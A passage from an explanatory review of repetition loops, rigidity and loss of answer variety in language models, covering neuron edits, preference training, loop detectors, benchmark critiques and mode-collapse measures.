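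The one-neuron edit did much worse on the held-out prompts. It ended five of the six loops but caused three new ones, and the number of outputs that finished naturally fell from 90 to 81 of 96. The two-neuron edit removed more loops, but with reasoning on, E2B finished only 33 of 48 outputs, down from 44, and listed fewer distinct items. The other models finished about as often as before, and scores on standard benchmarks changed little.

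All 46 held-out loops occurred on the reworded prompts, so the test can't show whether the edits would prevent loops on other tasks. The test also used few prompts. When the researchers allowed for variation among prompts, the 95% interval for the overall reduction was 1.8 to 18.0 percentage points, and the interval for each individual model included zero.

The E4B edit avoided the broken code seen with a strong repetition penalty. With a penalty of 1.30, at least 20 of E4B's 30 attempts at one long Rust program contained invented commands or other broken code. The edited model, run without a penalty, produced no such code on the same prompt.

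### Random controls and unstable rankings

For each model, Lazaridis and colleagues also made five random edits with the same operations, layers and number of components. The table gives the number of loops in 48 held-out outputs.

| Model | Reasoning | Unedited | Chosen edit | Random edits, mean (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B, two neurons | On | 0 | 1 | 0.6 (0–2) |
| E2B, two neurons | Off | 6 | 0 | 4.0 (3–5) |
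| E4B | On | 9 | 2 | 6.4 (4–8) |
| E4B | Off | 9 | 0 | 8.2 (7–10) |
| 31B | On | 13 | 3 | 8.4 (5–11) |
| 31B | Off | 0 | 0 | 0.2 (0–1) |
| 26B | On | 5 | 2 | 2.4 (1–4) |
| 26B | Off | 4 | 4 | 3.2 (2–5) |

The chosen edit beat all five random ones for E4B in both modes, for E2B without reasoning, and for 31B with reasoning. For 26B, it did no better than editing random experts. The two remaining settings had no loops to remove.

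Random edits also removed some loops. In 31B with reasoning on, every random set left fewer loops than the unedited model had, with an average reduction of about a third. Someone comparing only the results before and after the chosen edit would have credited all of the improvement to the chosen neurons. With only five random sets, an edit no better than random would still rank first about one time in six. But for E4B without reasoning, the gap between 0 loops and 7 to 10 is too large to dismiss as chance.

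The neuron rankings were much less stable than the results of the edits. When the researchers repeated the analysis on six looping outputs from each of E4B and 31B, the layer with the strongest signal was never the layer they had edited. Neuron scores for different outputs from the same prompt had an average rank correlation of 0.056 in E4B and 0.122 in 31B, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

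These low correlations may exaggerate the disagreement, because most of the thousands of neurons in a layer probably have scores near zero, where their order is largely noise. The overlap between the top 100 neurons averaged 9.7% in E4B and 20.5% in 31B. Two random lists of 100 from a layer of E4B's size, about 10,000 neurons, would overlap by about 1%. Some neurons do recur, then, but they could be ones that are very active in any text. Lazaridis and colleagues reasonably use the ranking to find candidate neurons and judge them by testing whole outputs.

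### Why the best edit was not where the signal was strongest

In E2B, the layer sweep pointed to layers 13 to 15, but the most effective edit was to a neuron in layer 10. In the output used for the sweep, the model gave "Scor", the start of "Scorpius", a probability of 0.99997. Zeroing the MLP in layer 13 lowered this to 0.017, and zeroing the one in layer 15 lowered it to 0.002, but zeroing the layer-10 neuron changed it by less than 0.0001. However, when the researchers removed loop-favouring neurons in layer 15 and generated whole outputs, the model settled on a different constellation.

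Their explanation is that later layers write the repeated word, while the layer-10 neuron makes repetition slightly more likely at each of hundreds of tokens. They didn't directly measure whether these small effects add up. The sweep would also have missed a fairly strong effect, because the probability was already so close to 1. A probability of 0.99997 corresponds to log-odds of about 10.4, so lowering the log-odds by 1 would change the probability by only 0.00005. The same change earlier in the text, when the repeated name had a probability of 0.5, would lower it to 0.27. A neuron that matters a good deal while a loop is forming can therefore seem irrelevant if it is tested after the loop is established.

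Zeroing the three strongest loop-favouring neurons in layer 10 reduced E2B's development loops from 13 to 4. In the four outputs that still looped, the model repeated different constellation names. Other neurons evidently could favour repetition enough to sustain a loop. Suppose a repeated name leads its closest rival by 1.4 in log-odds, with 0.8 coming from the strongest neuron and 0.2 from each of the next two. Removing all three leaves a lead of 0.2, so the repeated name still wins under greedy decoding. Reversing only the strongest neuron lowers the lead by 1.6, which puts the name 0.2 behind.

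A similar gap between locating and editing appears in work on stored facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could state correctly. To locate a fact, they added noise to its subject, restored the normal values in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. They then edited single layers to make the model give a false answer. At layer 6, the usual layer for such edits, the correlation between the strength of the location signal and the success of the edit was −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the location signal raised this to 94.8%.

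Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers contribute. If so, finding where a model carries information is a different problem from finding where to change its output. Likewise, the layers that write the repeated word in a loop may not be the best place to prevent the repetition.

### Self-correction loops after editing

The larger models needed longer outputs to show what else went wrong. With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens and reasoning on, the edited E2B and E4B finished at least 46 of 48 outputs on the three most difficult prompts. The 26B and 31B models finished far fewer:

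| Model | Verbatim loop | List collapse | Still correcting itself at the limit | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26B, unedited | 17 | 0 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B, edited | 6 | 4 | 29 | 9 |
| 31B, unedited | 24 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, edited | 10 | 2 | 26 | 10 |

The edits removed more than half of the verbatim loops, but the number of unfinished outputs rose from 34 to 39 in 26B and from 32 to 38 in 31B. More of these outputs ended in self-correction. Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that the models lacked a precise fact, such as an episode title, which no edit against repetition could supply. As observed earlier, circling in varied wording can also turn into a verbatim loop, so the edits may have blocked that last step without stopping the circling.

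The increase in self-correction doesn't by itself mean that the edits made it more likely. Once an output falls into a verbatim loop, it can't circle in other ways, such as self-correction, so preventing the loop gives them more time to appear.

On the constellation prompt, though, the 31B edit seems to have done harm. With a 4,000-token limit, the unedited model completed the list on five of eight seeds, and the edited model on one. The unedited model usually checked its coverage letter by letter, noting that no names began with W, X, Y or Z. The edited model mostly skipped this check and kept correcting itself. In some of the longer outputs, the loop detector had wrongly flagged the check as a list collapse. Five of the 14 development loops in 31B were list collapses on this prompt, so part of the apparent improvement there may come from losing a useful check.

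Disabling experts that were active during self-correction in 26B eliminated late verbatim loops, but the model began to loop on the Pokémon list with five of eight seeds. Ordinary checking may depend on those experts. A repetition penalty of 1.15 reduced unfinished outputs from 34 to 19 in the unedited 26B model, but only from 32 to 30 in the unedited 31B model. Self-correction may therefore depend more on repeated wording in 26B than in 31B.

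### Two detectors and two more model families

To test whether editing works outside Gemma, Lazaridis and colleagues reversed 100 neurons in layer 12 of Qwen3.5-4B and ran the edited model on 400 new prompts. They counted loops with their own detector and with one from Antidoom, a Liquid AI project. The Antidoom detector counts a loop when a passage repeats at least four times and covers at least 60 characters.

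Antidoom flagged 181 of the unedited model's outputs, the other detector flagged 74, and both flagged 71 of the same outputs. Most of the disagreement came from the 110 outputs that only Antidoom flagged. Their repeated passages were typically about 322 characters long, which is generally beyond the other detector's 40-token limit.

Human reviewers judged 44 of 81 Gemma outputs to be repetitive. The Lazaridis detector found 36 of these, and the Antidoom detector found 26. Twelve of Antidoom's misses were list collapses. A measured loop rate therefore depends on how well the detector detects the kinds of loops a model produces.

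The Qwen edit lowered the loop count by about 43% with either detector, from 181 to 104 with Antidoom's and from 74 to 42 with the other. By Antidoom's count, the edit ended 111 loops and introduced 34. The other detector found only 71 of the original 181, so it had missed at least 40 of the 111 that ended. The edit therefore affected loops with both long and short repeated passages.

In LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, a small reasoning model from Liquid AI, zeroing 100 chosen neurons reduced loops from four to one across nine held-out outputs, but one of five random edits did equally well. This is too little evidence to conclude that the chosen neurons had a special role.

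### Preference training at the start of a loop

Preference training gives a model examples of a better and a worse continuation and adjusts its weights to favour the better one. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, a July 2026 post, describes Antidoom, software that applies this method to loops. Antidoom finds the first token of the first repeat in a looping output, then trains the model to prefer up to 20 other tokens that had a high probability at that position over that token. A further term in the training objective limits changes to the rest of the vocabulary.

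In Liquid AI's tests, the share of looping outputs fell from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B, and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, reports that the same recipe reduced loops from 5.4% to 1.9% of outputs in a model with 375 billion parameters.

Liquid AI attributes loops to three combined causes. An uncertain model falls back on tokens that training has made too likely, the repeated text then reinforces itself, and a low sampling temperature makes the loop harder to escape. In the LFM model, the five most common starting tokens ("the", "So", "Alternatively", "Wait" and "But") began only 24% of the loops. After one round of training, other tokens sometimes began to trigger loops, so Liquid AI recommends further rounds. This suggests that loops can start from many different tokens, even if the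 later reinforcement is the same.

Lazaridis and colleagues compared this training with their own edits. On the 400 Qwen prompts, the training removed every loop that either detector had found. But only 68 of the 181 outputs that Antidoom had originally flagged now finished, and the other 113 still ran to the token limit. Across all 400 prompts, 95 outputs finished with the unedited model, 166 after the neuron edit and 189 after preference training. Longer training left 23 to 26 loops, depending on the detector, and lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, from 88.2% to 15.4%.

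On E4B the ranking reversed. Preference training left held-out loops at 18 of 96, while zeroing three neurons reduced them to 2. The training may have failed for lack of data, since E4B had only 2,080 training pairs, compared with 20,000 for Qwen.

Antidoom trains the model at the point where a loop begins, so it should mainly lower R, the chance of entering a loop, in the bound R × ρ^ℓ. It could also weaken self-reinforcement, but neither study reports measuring this. Feeding the trained model repeated text would show whether its confidence still rises with each copy, as happened after ScaleGrad.

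Preference training, like other training against repetition, can reduce repetition whatever its internal cause. *DeLoop* (2026) uses it on AI agents that repeat an action, training them to choose a different action in the same situation.

### What a successful fix shows about cause

A successful edit shows that the changed components can influence a behaviour. It is weaker evidence that they normally cause it, and how much weaker depends on the edit. Zeroing the three E4B neurons only removed their output, and zeroing random neurons in the same layer had much less effect, so there is fairly good evidence that the chosen neurons contributed to the loops. Reversing the E2B neuron added an effect against repetition that the original model never had, which might stop a loop even if the neuron had played little part in starting it.

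Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show that a successful edit can be misleading about where a behavior is located in a model. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Previous work had identified 16 heads that seemed to represent truthfulness, and a simple edit to these heads worked much better than the same kind of edit to random ones. Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, and random heads were often as effective as the chosen ones. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time, and five of these edits worked about as well as training the whole model.

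This matters for the Gemma controls, because the researchers reused the operations they had selected for the chosen neurons and didn't search for the best edit for the random neurons. The objection is weaker for zeroing than for reversal or amplification, since training a new direction for each head gives far more freedom than switching a neuron off. The two remedies for Qwen raise the same doubt about location, because they removed many of the same loops by changing different layers. The neuron edit changed layer 12, while preference training changed the last five layers and the output layer.

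A single edit can also reduce two types of loop that don't share a mechanism. In E4B's development outputs, zeroing three neurons removed both verbatim loops and reduced list collapses from 12 to 2. These neurons may belong to a copying process that causes both types. They may instead affect something earlier, such as how readily the model settles on an uncertain answer, after which different processes produce each type of loop. They could also act later, by raising the probability of whichever token is already most likely. All three explanations fit the loop counts, and two verbatim loops are very few to generalise from.

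Large edits can also combine separate fixes. The 31B edit zeroed 1,000 neurons chosen from a *Firefly* loop and 100 chosen from a loop on *The Wire*, with 38 in both sets. Zeroing both sets removed all 13 development loops with reasoning on. Zeroing only neurons that ranked highly for both prompts left 9 to 11 loops. Each prompt may depend on its own neurons, or the shared sets may have failed because they contained only 10 to 33 neurons.

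Another result suggests some overlap. Zeroing 1,000 neurons chosen using *The Wire* prompt alone reduced the number of loops from 13 to four. Eight of the original loops were on other prompts, so at least four of those disappeared. This isn't clear evidence of a shared mechanism, though, because zeroing random sets of about the same size also removed loops from the 31B model.

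## Loops in long reasoning and failure to change approach

The edits to Gemma 4 removed many verbatim loops, but the larger models often kept correcting themselves until they reached the length limit. This circling in varied wording may have its own cause, or it may be an earlier stage of the process that produces verbatim loops, one the edits didn't affect. Reasoning models, which write long working before they answer, circle often enough that researchers can use them to study the question. These models are also known for rigidity, which some researchers think is related to the circling.

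### What LoopBench measures

Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems written by GPT-5 that tend to provoke loops. The problems are split evenly across seven tasks. Three are long calculations (square roots, long division and Newton's method), and four are logic problems (Tower of Hanoi, truth-tellers and liars, path planning and logical paradoxes). The model is told to write out every step. Repeating digits count as a numerical loop if they run past 500 tokens, and repeating sentences count as a statement loop if they recur more than a set number of times.

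For some of the problems, a correct answer is hard to tell from a loop. One printed example asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the right answer ends in 700 zeros, and a model that writes it one digit per token would count as looping.

Another example has no solution. It asks for a path from (0,0,0,0) to (9,9,9,9) that changes one coordinate by 1 at each move and avoids every point whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3. Each move changes the sum by 1, so any path that takes the sum from 0 to 36 must pass through a point where it is 3, which is forbidden. Duan and colleagues trace statement loops to impasses in the model's reasoning, but here the problem itself creates the impasse. It is unclear how many other LoopBench problems have no solution, but loop rates on the benchmark may be a poor guide to how often models loop on solvable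 problems. At the middle temperature setting, no model fell into statement loops on more than two of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition.

The two kinds of loop responded differently to sampling. The table gives the share of LoopBench outputs that looped at three temperatures.

| Model | Loop type | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Statement | 61.4% | 44.9% | 3.9% |
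| | Numerical | 30.6% | 17.1% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Statement | 7.6% | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| | Numerical | 33.4% | 26.4% | 18.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Statement | 33.4% | 13.4% | 9.0% |
| | Numerical | 19.7% | 27.8% | 38.9% |

Statement loops became much rarer as the temperature rose, while numerical loops declined less or increased. The number of tokens available to the sampler also rose with temperature. One explanation is that statement loops begin at uncertain points, where random sampling can change the text's direction, while a run of repeating digits leaves little uncertainty about the next digit. Correct runs of repeating digits would also persist at higher temperatures.

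Model size also affected the two types of loop differently. Duan and colleagues report no significant link between a model's size and its overall tendency to loop, but from the 8-billion to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, statement loops fell from 10.4% to 4.3% at the middle setting, while numerical loops rose from 18.9% to 26.4%. The fall in statement loops agrees with Pipis and colleagues, who found that larger models loop less within each family. It also agrees with *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), which defines a reasoning loop as repeatedly returning to a line of work that the model has already rejected. In failed attempts at AIME problems, larger models did this less often.

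### Circling before the text repeats

Early in a statement loop, the model's internal states already cycle and it keeps returning to the same kind of step, but its wording still varies and the numbers may too. The recurring sentences mostly express doubt, such as "Wait, maybe I misread the problem." An induction head that needs an exact match would have little to copy at this stage, but other heads might copy something more abstract, such as the pattern of proposing an idea and rejecting it.

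Once the wording repeats, the states at matching positions become nearly identical from one cycle to the next. Duan and colleagues call this state collapse and treat circular reasoning as distinct from ordinary text degeneration. But *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports the same convergence in GPT-2, which isn't a reasoning model. In a loop on the sentence "He was a man of great wealth and power", each of the ten states in the cycle approached its own fixed value. Since repetitive text makes the states repetitive in any case, the collapse doesn't show whether loops in the two kinds of model begin in the same way.

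The V-shaped attention pattern, which focuses on the first and most recent tokens, has a similar limit because it also appears in normal writing. Duan and colleagues also found that words such as "But" and "Wait", which become more frequent just before statement loops, receive more attention there. But their total attention would rise with their number even if each word received the usual amount. The researchers didn't test whether changing the attention would stop the loops.

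They did interrupt loops by inserting a sentence such as "Conclude now and provide the answer." Models then finished their reasoning within 4,000 more tokens in 58% to 80% of numerical loops. For statement loops, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model finished in 80% of cases, or 88% when the sentence was inserted before the text began to repeat. The same remedy therefore often ends both kinds of loop but, as with sampling penalties, this is weak evidence of a shared cause. Finishing the reasoning also doesn't mean that the answer was correct.

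### Warning signals in hidden states

To insert the sentence early, the software has to predict the loop. Duan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the model's states during loops from those in normal reasoning. For each new sentence i, the classifier takes the average final-layer state hᵢ and calculates a score:

xᵢ = w·hᵢ + b

The weights w and the constant b come from training, and a positive score means that the state looks like a loop. Single scores are noisy, so the method keeps a running total called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

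Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here r is the average score in normal reasoning. A score above r raises the total and a score below r lowers it, but never below zero. The alarm triggers when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row.

For example, suppose r is −0.5, the threshold is 1.5 and the alarm needs two sentences in a row.

| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
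| Score | −0.6 | −0.2 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Running total | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

The brief rise at sentence 2 disappears, while the sustained rise from sentence 4 sets off the alarm at sentence 6.

Across eight models, the method caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before the text repeated, on average 37 to 51 sentences early. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal outputs. The test sets contained similar numbers of looping and normal outputs, so a larger share of alarms would be false if loops were rarer. If only 5% of outputs looped, about one in seven alarms would be correct for a detector with the 7-billion-parameter model's figures (74% caught, 24% false alarms).

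The sentences before a loop are full of doubt, so the classifier may partly detect reconsideration, which is also common in reasoning that succeeds. This could explain some of the false alarms.

*Word Salad Chopper* (2025) reports a related signal for a wider range of behaviour. It counts verbatim repetition, repetition with slight variations and endless listing of cases as useless repetition. Such repetition took up more than 55% of the tokens that models wrote on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model's internal states at paragraph breaks differed depending on whether it was stuck. Software could use this difference to cut the text off and have the model continue from there, which shortened outputs with little loss of quality.

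A signal shared by different behaviours is modest evidence that they share a mechanism. A classifier can learn any feature the behaviours have in common, such as producing little new content, even if that feature has a different cause in each.

Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks cover only precise arithmetic and recursive reasoning, and that most of their internal measurements come from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. The main case study, a DeepSeek model, was built on Qwen, so the two families aren't fully independent.

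### Overriding an instruction

Rigidity can occur without repetition. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* tests for it with 164 problems that resemble well-known ones but have different answers. For the 84 mathematics problems, a language model proposed five unusual conditions for each of 220 existing problems. A second model and a human reviewer kept only the versions that were consistent and solvable and had a different answer from the original. The other 80 are well-known puzzles with a small change that makes them trivial. In one, a pair of rabbits is "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits stays the same. A reasoning model reinterpreted the phrase as temporarily infertile and calculated the Fibonacci sequence, as in the original puzzle.

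The researchers wanted to separate rigidity from misunderstanding. Another language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each attempt and judged whether the model had grasped the altered condition. The main score is the accuracy among attempts that passed this check:

| Model | Altered AIME problems, without → with long reasoning | Puzzles, without → with long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 45.1% → 33.3% | 74.3% → 38.3% |
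| Qwen3-235B | 46.2% → 24.1% | 74.2% → 38.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.6% → 50.5% | 70.1% → 69.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.8% → 57.0% | 80.0% → 65.9% |

Long reasoning made the Qwen models much worse but had little effect on Gemini's puzzle score or Claude's score on the altered AIME problems. The figures don't measure how often models overrode the instruction, because a wrong answer may also come from an ordinary mistake.

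The researchers describe three patterns in the failures: a model may reinterpret a simple condition in several ways, treat it as a typing error, or attend to only part of the instructions. They also measured the share of paragraphs in an attempt that were closer in meaning to the original problem's solution than to the correct one. Accuracy held up until this share reached about 40%, then fell sharply. In reasoning models, the share tended to grow as the attempt went on.

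Making Qwen3-32B answer after 2,000 tokens raised its score on the altered AIME problems from 33.3% to 53.7%, but lowered its score on the original problems from 75.4% to 31.1%. A model can evidently understand a condition, then abandon it as it reasons further. Hints to take the question literally helped less on the altered problems, with the best one raising the score to 45.3%.

The copying account of loops can't explain how the rigidity in these results starts. The familiar solution isn't in the prompt for an induction head to copy, so it must come from training. Once the model has written a few paragraphs of that solution, though, they become part of its context. The growing share of familiar paragraphs could mean that the model is continuing what it has already written, as it does in a loop, or that it keeps recalling the old solution.

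"Rigidity" can also mean the opposite pattern, in which a model settles on one line of reasoning too early. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* suggests that this happens in the model's middle layers and causes it to miss alternative solutions. In Qwen3-8B, attention in roughly layers 15 to 30 was more narrowly focused during short reasoning than during long reasoning. Here, longer reasoning makes the model less rigid. The same tendency to reconsider could help on this task, which rewards looking for more interpretations, but hurt on the other task, which rewards accepting the obvious one.

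### Card sorting and failure to use feedback

Psychologists test flexibility with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The participant sorts cards by colour, shape or number and learns only whether each choice was right. The sorting rule changes without warning after a run of correct choices. A perseverative error is a choice that still follows the old rule.

*Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) tested 30 people and three models from 2024 on a 64-card version. Ten correct choices in a row completed a category, and the rule then changed. The models took the test ten times in each condition. The figures below are averages for cards described in text.

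| Participant | Categories completed | Perseverative errors |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, step by step | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct answers | 0.5 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4o, direct answers | 0.3 | 11.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, step by step | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, direct answers | 0.4 | 10.1 |

Even a perfectly flexible participant will make some perseverative errors, because nobody can know the rule has changed until a choice is marked wrong. Someone who completes five categories will usually make at least four of these errors, so Claude's 6.3 is close to the minimum.

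The averages for direct answers understate how persistently the models followed old rules. Claude's average of 0.5 completed categories evidently came from five runs that completed one category and five that completed none. A model can't follow an old rule before the first rule change, so all the perseverative errors should belong to the five runs that completed a category, about 32 in each. Those runs had roughly 48 cards left after the rule changed, so Claude kept using the old rule on about two thirds of them. A low count of perseverative errors doesn't necessarily show flexibility either. When the cards were images and the models answered directly, they made few such errors because they mostly failed to follow any rule.

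Step-by-step reasoning nearly eliminated perseveration in card sorting, but long reasoning often worsened instruction overriding in the altered problems, so the two tests probably measure different failures. In card sorting, written reasoning helps the model detect that feedback contradicts its rule. The condition in the altered problems is already clear, and further reasoning gives the model more chances to treat it as uncertain.

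Other researchers found less flexibility. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), every model scored well below humans, and perseverative errors didn't fall as the models saw more examples of the new rule. Different models and prompts may explain the disagreement with Hao and colleagues. Studies also define perseverative errors differently. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) counts a return to any rule that feedback has already excluded. It separately counts errors made after a model has found the right rule, which reflect trouble keeping a new rule rather than dropping an old one.

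Perseveration in card sorting may resemble looping more than instruction overriding does. By the time the rule changes, the context contains at least ten examples of the model applying the old rule, and the model could be continuing that pattern. None of these studies examined the models' internals to check.

AI agents provide more direct evidence that copying can look like commitment to a strategy. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies small models that use software tools and often repeat a command immediately after seeing it fail. In one case, a model wrote the same faulty command five more times. When the researchers blocked the exact repeat, the model kept the command and added pieces of the error message to it. The researchers conclude that it was copying from the transcript.

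### The claim of a single inertia

Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) make the clearest case for a single mechanism in *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering*. They compare a reasoning model to a moving object, with overthinking (continuing to check after it has an answer) as inertia of motion and rigidity as inertia of direction. They propose that both problems tend to emerge at turning points in the reasoning, which show up as sudden changes in the model's hidden state.

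Their method, STARS, works in four steps:

1. It looks for a spike. With hₜ as the state at token t in a chosen layer, it calculates the relative change sₜ = ‖hₜ − hₜ₋₁‖ / ‖hₜ₋₁‖. A spike is a value far above the median.
2. It checks for a reversal by comparing the latest change, vₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁, with the one before it. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions. A value below −0.2 counts as a reversal.
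3. It compares hₜ with the states stored at earlier reversals. A cosine above 0.9 with any of them counts as a loop, and anything lower counts as a new conflict.
4. It inserts a message into the text. For a loop, the message tells the model that its thinking is looping and asks for a simpler approach. For a new conflict, the message asks it to check that its new direction is grounded in the problem.

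The method reads the model's internal state to decide when to add text, but never changes that state, despite the word "steering" in the title.

The researchers tested STARS on 52 of the altered mathematics problems from *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, on AIME problems and on other sets. They also tried a fixed prompt hint that warned of an unusual condition and told the model not to overinterpret it. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

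| Model | Altered problems: unaided / hint / STARS | AIME 2025: unaided / hint / STARS |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 46.5% / 50.4% / 53.1% | 22.7% / 23.3% / 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 48.1% / 47.7% / 54.6% | 39.3% / 38.0% / 43.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.5% / 67.7% / 58.9% | 70.7% / 76.0% / 77.3% |

STARS improved on the unaided model in every case shown, but the problem sets are small. The 6.5-point gain for the 7-billion-parameter model amounts to between three and four problems out of 52. On Qwen3-4B, the plain hint helped much more with the altered problems.

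Another doubt is that Lee, Kim and Lee chose their settings using test sets. They tried nine combinations of the reversal and recurrence thresholds on the 7-billion-parameter model and chose one that did well on both the altered problems and AIME 2024. All nine beat the unaided model on the altered problems, but six did worse than it on AIME 2024. The benefit for rigidity therefore looks more dependable than the benefit for long competition problems.

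### Whether the name or the signal unites them

A spike alone doesn't show inertia. Lee, Kim and Lee examined 151 spikes by hand and found that 110 marked useful steps, such as starting a calculation. The other 41 came with hesitation, self-doubt or the start of a loop, but their size didn't distinguish them from the useful ones. Overthinking and rigidity might both produce spikes only because both involve moving from one step to another, as all reasoning does.

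The reversal test is also weaker than it sounds. The latest change is hₜ − hₜ₋₁ and the one before it is hₜ₋₁ − hₜ₋₂, so the middle state appears in both with opposite signs. If three successive states have equal length and are at right angles to one another, the cosine between the two changes is −0.5, well past the threshold of −0.2, even though the model hasn't reversed course. At most spikes the cosine was closer to zero than −0.5, so the test does filter out many spikes, but a value below −0.2 need not reflect a conflict in the reasoning.

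STARS reads the layer where spikes stood out most, which was layer 27 in the smallest model, layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and layer 2 in Qwen3-4B. The researchers didn't test whether the same layer was best for detecting both problems. At layer 2, the state still depends heavily on the current token, so two states could be similar because the model has written "Wait" twice, even if its reasoning has moved on.

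On the altered problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 54.6% when overthinking and rigidity each got the matching message and 53.8% when the messages were swapped, a difference of less than one problem. If the two needed different treatment, the swap should have done harm. Using only reversals, without the check for loops, gave 53.5%. Most of the benefit seems to come from prompting the model to reconsider at certain moments. This could mean that overthinking and rigidity share a cause, but a general prompt to reconsider might also help with unrelated mistakes. The main ablations don't test the same messages at random moments, which would show whether the spikes matter.

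The researchers also did not measure overthinking and rigidity separately. They report accuracy and length but do not count redundant checks, verbatim loops or overridden conditions. A higher score on the altered problems could therefore come from less rigidity, less repetition or fewer ordinary errors. So far, the grouping of overthinking with rigidity rests more on a shared name than on evidence.

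Studies that change a model's internal states tend to separate these behaviours. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), describes studies in which carrying out a step, reflecting on it and moving to another approach correspond to different directions in a model's activity. Pushing the state towards carrying out steps reduced excessive deliberation. *Reflection Steering* (2026) estimates a direction for reflection by comparing states during reflective and non-reflective text, then removes the part that overlaps with reasoning in general. It claims to separate reflection from general reasoning only partially.

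*When Reasoning Goes Astray* comes closer to a direct comparison. Its method addresses both excessive reflection and persistent looping. It first classifies the model's current state, then shifts abnormal attention towards the pattern seen in normal reasoning. The researchers argue that the two behaviours can have different mechanisms even though both waste tokens. The method doesn't address rigidity.

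No study seems to have tested verbatim loops and rigidity in the same model with the same internal intervention. Steering along a reflection direction would be a natural choice, because it should affect the behaviours differently. Weakening reflection should reduce statement loops if repeated doubt triggers them, and should reduce instruction overriding if further reasoning leads the model to drop a condition it had understood. It should have little effect on numerical loops and might worsen perseveration in card sorting.

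## Sameness across separate answers

A reader can spot a loop or an overridden instruction in a single output, but can't spot sameness across answers that way, because each answer may be fluent, correct and free of repetition. For example, if a hundred people ask for a metaphor about time, each may get a differently worded sentence about a river.

Researchers usually call this mode collapse. The term comes from work on generative adversarial networks, an earlier kind of generative model. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) points out that people apply the term loosely to language models, for almost any loss of variety.

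### Counting repeated answers

Suppose someone asks a model ten separate times to name a tree. In one case, nine answers are "oak" and one is "maple". In the other, all ten answers differ.

| Measure | Nine to one | All different |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.325 | 2.303 |
| Effective number of answers | 1.38 | 10 |
| Chance that two of the ten match | 80% | 0% |

The first entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, and its exponential is 1.38, so the model in effect offers little more than one choice. The last row gives the collision probability, which for the first case is (9 × 8)/(10 × 9), the chance of drawing "oak" twice. The effective number can't exceed 10 in a sample of ten answers, so the second model might be able to name hundreds of trees or only a dozen.

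*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models 96 questions of this kind, eight times each, and counted exact matches. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees named. When asked simply to pick a word, models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. Models that did not give the most common answer mostly gave the second most common. For example, "mustard" made up 91% of the condiments other than "ketchup".

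People have favourites too, but the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories with data on human answers. Word frequency doesn't explain this. The models' favourites averaged 63% of answers, but would have averaged 12% if the models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to how common each word is in ordinary text.

### Similarity scores and the Artificial Hivemind

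Longer answers rarely match exactly, so *Artificial Hivemind* compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The researchers had 25 models answer 100 open-ended prompts 50 times each. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Answers to unrelated prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a page about success and wealth.

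Schaeffer and colleagues object that answers to unrelated prompts are too easy a comparison. Two answers to one prompt share a topic, a language and a format, so they score as similar even when their ideas differ. When they paired answers that expressed different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor, the median similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61.2% of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling rule meant to increase variety. An effect remains, but it is much smaller than the original comparison suggests.

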